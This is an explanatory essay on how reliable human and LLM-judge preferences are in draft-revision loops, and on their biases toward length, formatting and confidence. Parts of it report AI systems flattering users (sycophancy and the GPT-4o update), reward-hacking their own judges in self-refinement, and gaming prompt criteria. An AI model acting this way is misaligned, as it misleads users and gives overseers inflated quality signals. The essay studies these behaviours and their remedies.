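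Averaging several people's judgments helps reduce errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority verdict of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But averaging also erases differences in taste. If 60% of a colleague's friends want a funny speech and 40% a solemn one, the majority of a large enough group will almost always choose the funny one. Reward models can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard ones predicted a winner about as decisively when people were divided as when they agreed. A loop that serves one user avoids this problem, because it needs only that user's picks to be consistent.

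With one pick per anonymous person, nobody can tell error from taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this. Suppose a group splits evenly between two drafts. Everyone may be guessing, or half may firmly want one draft and half the other, or everyone may see a tie and choose only because they have to. The solution is to ask the same people again:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

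Here *D* is how often two picks disagree, measured once for picks by different people and once for repeat picks by the same person, and τ measures lasting differences in taste. If everyone guesses, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If half the group always picks one option and the other half always picks the other, different people disagree 50% of the time, nobody disagrees with themselves, and τ is 1. Repeat picks can't show whether someone was guessing or had to choose between options they liked equally, so people also need a way to say that they have no preference.

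### Does one person make the same pick twice?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the most relevant test of repeatability, because its participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

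If every mismatch were a reversal, a pick would be right about 80% of the time and carry 0.28 bits of information. The true figures are probably somewhat better, because a change to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. Most revision sessions are also shorter than three days, and a user who remembers their last pick is likely to repeat it.

People in the memory study agreed with themselves less often than InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other. The two studies used different answers, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure how much of the disagreement was taste. In the memory study, the same recent model wrote both answers in each pair, which probably made many of the choices close.

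People can be much more consistent when the question is more factual. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were from 1 to 5. When a pair came up again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. They also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical answers. So unstable preferences don't necessarily come from careless reading.

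### Do picks contradict each other?

Pairwise picks among three drafts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There are eight possible sets of picks. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that are transitive, and the other two are cycles, so random picks would produce a cycle 25% of the time. People do so much less often, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. LLM judges form cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's picks generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo.

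One study seems to show that people are far less coherent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate students compared every pair among six answers to a question. Two students judged each pair, in opposite orders, which made 30 judgements per question. Getting a consistent ranking would have required changing 6.5 of the 30 judgements when all six answers came from one model, and 2.2 when they came from six models of varying ability.

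Most of these conflicts were disagreements between two students about the same pair, not cycles. Each such pair required changing at least one judgement, and there were about 5.0 of them per question with one model and 2.2 with six. Contradictions between pairs account for the remaining changes, about 1.5 per question with one model, whose answers were similar, and almost none with six, whose answers were different.

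Even a real cycle doesn't prove that someone chose at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's cycles can come from a mixture of coherent rankings. A user's picks could also form a cycle if they judge speeches by humour, warmth and brevity at different moments. If humour gives the order A, B, C, warmth gives B, C, A, and brevity gives C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses cycles to measure one person's consistency without asking the same question twice, but only for tasks where the criterion stays fixed.

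Such contradictions can't show up within one round of best-and-worst selection, because a best pick and a worst pick are always consistent with some ranking. A conflict can appear only if a draft returns in a later round.

### Do people stand by their picks?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their pick. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to point out 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

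One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the name's link to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean the original picks were random. People saw only one answer on the second page, and they had no personal stake in the questions. Some explanations described the answer the person had chosen, so these people may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap. Someone revising a retirement speech would surely notice if a list of job titles replaced the photocopier story, but perhaps not if one version of the story replaced another.

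The experiment gives more cause to doubt people's reasons than their picks. Participants could explain a choice they hadn't made, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. If a loop includes a question about why the user picked a draft, some answers may be made up.

### Why picks get noisier as drafts improve

*Luce's choice rule* extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of candidates. Each candidate has a positive weight *w*, and the chance that a person picks it is its share of the total:

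$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose one of six drafts is better than the other five, which are equally good and have a weight of 1. The last column shows how often a person would make the same pick if they chose from the same six drafts twice:

| Weight of the best draft | Picked against one other | Picked among six | Same pick twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 67% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% | 30% |
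| 2 | 67% | 29% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 17% |

The best draft is picked 10/15 of the time when its weight is 10, but only 2/7 of the time when its weight is 2. The lower weight is likely in later rounds, once the model has fixed the obvious faults and all the drafts are decent. In every row, the worst pick is no better than a guess, because the other five drafts are equally good.

Wrong picks also do less harm when the drafts are close. On the reward-model scale, where a score is the logarithm of the weight, the best draft leads by 2.3 when its weight is 10, and the average loss from picking the wrong draft is about 0.8. When its weight is 2, the lead is 0.7 and the average loss is about 0.5. Late rounds are therefore fairly safe for the user, but the model should not rely much on those picks.

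Feng and colleagues' results fit the rule. The table shows how often the verdict on a pair changed when the order was reversed, including changes to or from a tie. For people, it compares two different students:

| Chooser | Answers from six models | All answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

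*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar range for people, from about 85% agreement down to about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same model. Jha's data are an exception, since experts and ordinary crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. That may be because the gap between two models' average quality is a poor predictor of the gap between any one pair of their answers.

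### How consistent are LLM judges?

A reward model scores each draft separately, so the order of the drafts can't affect its pick, but order often changes an LLM judge's pick. Jha tested three open models from 2026 as judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. They reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Order affects stronger models too. *Distill, Debate, Discover* found that Claude Opus 4.8 was consistent in only 72% to 76% of comparisons of the significance and clarity of research ideas.

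Small technical details can matter even more. One of Jha's judges gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of pairs when the only change was whether it answered with a bare digit or in a structured data format.

LLM judges also give up their picks easily. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this when they could reread their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When told of a suggestion that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched its pick 91% of the time.

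Duel-Evolve runs each comparison in both orders and discards any pair with conflicting verdicts, which removes the most obvious errors. Feng and colleagues also reduced order conflicts by 16% by having judges write down their criteria once per question, before making any comparisons. Panels of several models improved consistency a little, while debates between copies of one model usually reduced it.

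### Training on unreliable picks

Unreliable picks can still improve a model if training uses them carefully. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated poor supervision by having a small model teach a larger one. The small model wrote example answers, many of them wrong, for the larger model to train on. It then compared pairs of answers, also making many mistakes. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

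Direct preference optimisation on these comparisons brought little or no improvement over the first stage of training, and sometimes made the model worse, though it did help when the chooser could check the correct answers. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results to a trade-off in setting β, the constant that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The model learned the chooser's mistakes when it was allowed to move far, but couldn't unlearn the errors in the examples when it was kept close.

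Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Have the chooser compare each new answer with the existing example. Preferred answers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the examples per round, starting with the most confident picks.
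4. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, then repeat the process.

This beat direct preference optimisation in all four experiments. Mistakes do limited harm. For example, if the old and new answers conflict on 100 questions and each is right on 50, a chooser who is right 70% of the time leaves 70 correct examples instead of 50. Replacing examples without any comparisons made the model worse, so the picks were necessary.

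Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, took the term literally and described an unmapped forest. Another worker replaced that answer with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Label refinement improved the model in both rounds, while direct preference optimisation improved it slowly or levelled off.

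The human trial is a better test of bad examples than of bad picks. Ye and colleagues note that the trial's results most resemble their simulations with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons, so people could evidently still compare answers fairly well in under a minute.

A revision loop that keeps the old favourite until a new draft beats it uses picks in a similar way. But a single wrong pick matters more in the loop because it keeps only one favourite, while errors across 1,000 examples can partly cancel out.

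### How to detect an unreliable pick

The most direct method is to repeat a question. If a user is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three picks between the same two drafts is right 90% of the time. In practice, people remember their choices, so the gain would be smaller. In the memory study, the researchers found from repeated questions that the "slightly better" picks were unstable, so they trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 of 821 judgements marked "much better".

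A loop can also let users declare a tie when no draft stands out, but people differ in how often they do so. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some experts judging aesthetic quality never declared a tie, while others did in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A tie may therefore mean that the drafts are equally good, or only that the user doesn't want to decide.

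Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless users instead of careless picks. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from models of known strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, prefers it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

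If μ is 74%, a user who pays full attention picks the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, one who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time, and one halfway between picks it 62% of the time. Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 picks each, then dropped the least attentive fifth of users before preference tuning. In four tests, this raised the tuned model's win rate over the untuned model by one to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. Dropping these users made no difference when both answers came from the same model.

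A reward model simulated all the users, with random choices for the careless ones. Real users may prefer a weaker model's answers for good reasons, such as brevity, and the method would classify them as inattentive. The method also needs dozens of picks per user, far more than anyone makes for one speech.

Response time may indicate how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold *b*. If the person values A more than B by *v*, they pick A with probability σ(2*bv*), which is the reward-model formula again. A larger *v* also makes the decision faster on average.

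Response times help when people disagree, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many slight ones, and you can't tell from picks alone how strong a preference is. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times make it possible to recover the average preference even when each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their method worked on simulated data and on people's choices between amounts of money paid at different times, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased.

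They did not test it on text, where reading takes up much of the time. The students in Feng and colleagues' study took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from six models and 10.4 minutes when they came from one. That fits the theory that close decisions take longer, but the single model, which was fairly strong, may also have written longer answers.

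## What biases do the picks carry, and does repetition amplify them?

Repeating a question reduces random error but not *bias*, which is error that tends to go in the same direction every time. A tired user may choose the wrong speech in one round and the right one in the next, but a user who unknowingly favours long speeches will lean towards the longer draft in every round.

In a revision loop, biases compound because each round starts from the last winner. Suppose each winner is 15% longer than the one before and the model copies its length. After five rounds, a two-minute speech takes about four minutes (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0). If each winner were instead equally likely to be longer or shorter by that factor, the speech would end up within 15% of its original length five times in eight, and would double only one time in 32.

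The speed of the drift depends on how much the drafts vary and how strongly length affects the picks. If length and appeal both follow bell curves, the best of five drafts is on average longer than a typical one by

$$1.16 \times r \times s$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' lengths and *r* is the correlation between a draft's length and its appeal to the chooser. With *s* at 20% and *r* at 0.3, the winner is about 7% longer than average, and length doubles in about ten rounds. The worst pick makes the pattern more visible to the model, because the rejected draft is on average 7% shorter than average, so the two marked drafts differ in length by about 14%.

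Favouring long drafts isn't always a mistake. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's chatbot comparison site, attributes many such biases to ordinary tendencies of human judgement, not to labelling errors. When someone is revising their own speech, preferring a longer draft is a bias only if they would regret the result, perhaps after seeing the audience's reaction.

### Length

People favour longer answers, but only moderately. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from the French site, where users compare two anonymous answers. With the other measured features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to about 52%. The increase was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. If the same holds for revisions, this preference would make a short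 draft grow quickly at first, then more slowly.

In a test with spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in LLM judges. But LLM judges differ greatly. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer answer minus how often it chose the shorter one. The last column shows how often each judge chose an answer with markdown formatting, such as bold text, headings and lists, minus how often it chose the same content in plain prose.

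| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A loop in which Llama makes the picks would probably produce longer and longer drafts, while one using Claude Sonnet 4 might shorten them. All five judges could recognise useful length, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time when the shorter one broke off early.

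### Position on the screen

Position hardly affects people who compare two answers side by side. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, the first answer won 49.94% of the time. Position may matter more with five long drafts on one page, since a user could easily skim the last ones. *compar:IA* warns that some voters may not read even two answers carefully.

Results on position bias in LLM judges seem to conflict. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found almost no overall preference for either position (0.04 at most). *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order was swapped.

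Both results can be right, because a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others has no overall bias, and Soumik's judges could also declare a tie. Some models do lean one way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini preferred it on 59%, which could be chance. Ai and colleagues' test is closer to the later rounds of a revision loop, when the drafts have become nearly identical.

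### Confident tone

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of a set of correct GPT-4 answers without these phrases, but only 47.8% with them. The larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%. In another test, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model.

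People in the same study judged answers by whether they were correct, but their task was to check facts, not to pick a favourite. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. A bias towards confident wording matters little for a retirement speech, but in a medical summary or a forecast it could remove a few honest caveats in every round.

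### Formatting

Bold text had the strongest link with winning among the formatting features that Zilinskas and colleagues measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.8% for headings and 3.3% for emoji. Lists made no clear difference after accounting for the other features. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, so voters also responded to something they could notice only by reading.

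LLM judges can be much more sensitive to formatting than people are. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs with identical content, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

In a larger comparison, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models favoured lists about as often as people did. Reward models and LLM judges both favoured vague answers that make many broad claims much more than people did. Reward models also overrated technical jargon, and their choices conflicted with those of most people on more than half of the jargon pairs.

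### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and a default version with no special instructions. In a separate test where a user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

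Yet participants liked the accurate version least. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Extra flattery didn't raise either score, perhaps because the default model was already agreeable. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Each participant rated only one assistant, so none chose between a frank draft and a flattering one.

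Bharadwaj and colleagues did offer that choice. People chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that these people were judging replies to someone else's opinion. A user who asks for a review of their own business plan is more like Naveed and Fain's participants, and may well mark the harshest review as worst.

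### Style or substance?

If the photocopier speech is also the longest and most confident of the five, the user's best and worst picks, given without reasons, can't show whether the user liked its substance or its style, and a model that copies the whole draft will copy both.

Even a very large number of picks may not show whether formatting itself sways voters, and a model with two picks has far less evidence. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with headings had 22.3% higher odds of winning when they looked at headings alone. The figure fell to 9.1% once they included other kinds of formatting, because answers with headings also tend to contain bold text and lists. They also found that better-rated models format more, and could not tell whether voters favour formatting or good answers tend to be well organised.

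Correcting for length sharply reduced TPO's gains, as one would expect if the loop both improves the content and makes responses longer.

### Essays edited five times

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether repetition amplifies a judge's errors. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers had a language model edit 23 personal essays, written by people for college applications, five times each. After each edit, the same model judged the essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 and writing suggestions for the next edit.

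For comparison, 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays by the same criteria. Each version had three readers, and nobody read more than one version from the same series of edits.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell at the last edit. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but saw little or no progress in depth, detail and style after the first edit, and sometimes a decline. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores eventually rose as well.

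In one printed example, the judge raised an essay's score for detail from 5 to 8 after a first edit that mostly reworded it. The original opened with wind "howling so loudly that I could barely hear the occasional car". In the edited version, the wind "howled loudly, drowning out the occasional passing car". The judge praised the edited essay's vivid sensory descriptions. The second edit added a closing reflection on leadership, and the third changed nothing.

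When the same model scored the essays without access to the earlier versions and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as the judge does not by itself explain the gap between model and human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge had different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge that share a model and a history make the same mistakes, so the writer drifts towards text that both overrate.

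The judge in this experiment gave scores and critiques, so the result doesn't transfer directly to picks alone. It is still a reason to keep the chooser separate from the writer, which happens automatically when a person picks.

No published test appears to have measured how one person's biases build up over repeated rounds of picking. The French votes are weak evidence that people may become less sensitive to formatting. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single user message, but only 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. The preference for length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Users chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may already have been more careful readers.

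### Revising the loser

Most revision loops build on the winner, but *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a method for improving prompts, revises the loser. An LLM judge compares the outputs of two prompts, picks the better output and writes feedback. A second model uses the feedback to revise the losing prompt, and the revised prompt joins the pool for later comparisons.

One experiment compared PrefPO, with and without an added rule to make only minimal changes, with TextGrad, which repeatedly revises a single prompt in response to written critiques. The comparison used 148 tasks with strict instructions, and an LLM judge flagged prompts that seemed to game the criteria. For example, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65 to leave a safety margin.

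| Method | Flagged for gaming | Growth in length | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which nobody had optimised, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The difference between the methods is still large. Singhal and colleagues suggest two causes for the difference. Comparisons may encourage more cautious edits than critiques of a single prompt do, and revising the loser gives changes fewer chances to accumulate.

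The experiment tests neither explanation separately, because it has no version of PrefPO that revises the winner. It also can't show the effect of picks alone, since the judge both chose and commented. For a speech, revising the loser would mean improving the draft that lists job titles and leaving the one with the photocopier story unchanged. That limits the drift, but most of the new text would start from a draft the user didn't like.

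A loop can game its judge without long prompts or elaborate tricks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that raised its scores by filling its text with terms the judge rewarded, without adding anything of substance.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory occurred in training rather than in a revision loop. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

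OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

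The same kind of feedback also helped the update pass its tests. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user feedback. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it illustrates why collecting more feedback doesn't remove bias, because individual tastes and careless clicks largely cancel out across millions of users, while widely shared preferences, including a liking for agreement, remain. A revision loop that puts the picks in the prompt at least limits the effect to one user's drafts.

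### Loss of variety

Copying the last winner also narrows the range of drafts the user can choose from. Suppose the first five drafts are a story, a list, a poem, a letter and a mock award citation. If the user picks the story and the model writes five variations on it, the other four approaches disappear after one round.

If every later draft copies the first winner, a random mistake can become permanent. In the earlier example, a draft five times as attractive as each of its five rivals won only half the time, so half of such sessions would be spent refining the wrong approach. Noise averages out only if a later round gives the user a chance to reverse the mistake.

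Restricting a loop to its highest-rated candidates may bring no benefit. Singhal and colleagues tried a version of PrefPO that always compared the two highest-rated prompts instead of two random ones. It passed 81.1% of the tasks, about the same as the ordinary version, but its prompts grew 6.4 times in length instead of 4.7. They attribute this to ratings based on too few comparisons, and suggest that a method promoting variety might work better.

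### Which remedies work?

Showing the drafts in a new random order each round turns any position bias into noise. The previous favourite should move too, or the user will soon learn where it is. With an LLM judge, the loop can run each comparison in both orders, as Duel-Evolve does, and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human choices by 4.7 percentage points. Combining it with scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The improvements for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be chance. Shuffling doesn't affect a preference for longer drafts, because a draft is the same length in any position.

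If all five drafts have about 280 words, the picks can't reward extra length. Fixing the length is simple and suits a speech with a time limit, but a user who wants a longer speech has to say so. Penalising length in a reward model is riskier. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, because the model now pleased the reward model through confidence instead of length. Among 30 published remedies for bias in preference training, they found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

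When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French rankings for style (length, formatting and language), 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The adjusted rankings agreed no better with independent tests of ability than the original ones did, so the correction may have removed some real quality along with the bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the wordy, vague or flattering answer lost. The models' rate of disagreement with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The drop was largest for vagueness (22.8 points) and small for length (3.4 points). For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did.

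A loop can replace one of the five revisions with a new draft written from the original request alone. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best of four revisions is only 0.13 standard deviations worse than the best of five. The new draft lets the user escape an early mistake and shows how long the speech was before the revisions began. But a user who favours long drafts will still tend to reject it, so new drafts do more to preserve variety than to correct bias.

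A second chooser helps only if their biases differ from the first chooser's. If three people each independently choose the longer draft 60% of the time, the majority chooses it 65% of the time, and with 11 people it does so 75% of the time. Voting therefore reduces noise but strengthens a shared bias. An LLM judge is a poor check on a person's bias toward formatting, since its own is often stronger. Someone who hasn't seen the earlier rounds may be more useful, as the judge without the history was in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

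Occasionally asking users why they picked a draft can show whether they chose it for its story or its length, but people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Changing one feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in their test pairs, is more reliable. After a few rounds, the model could cut the current favourite to its original length, keep the story and tone, and show both versions. If the user prefers the shorter one, they did not want the extra length, and the next round can start from that version.
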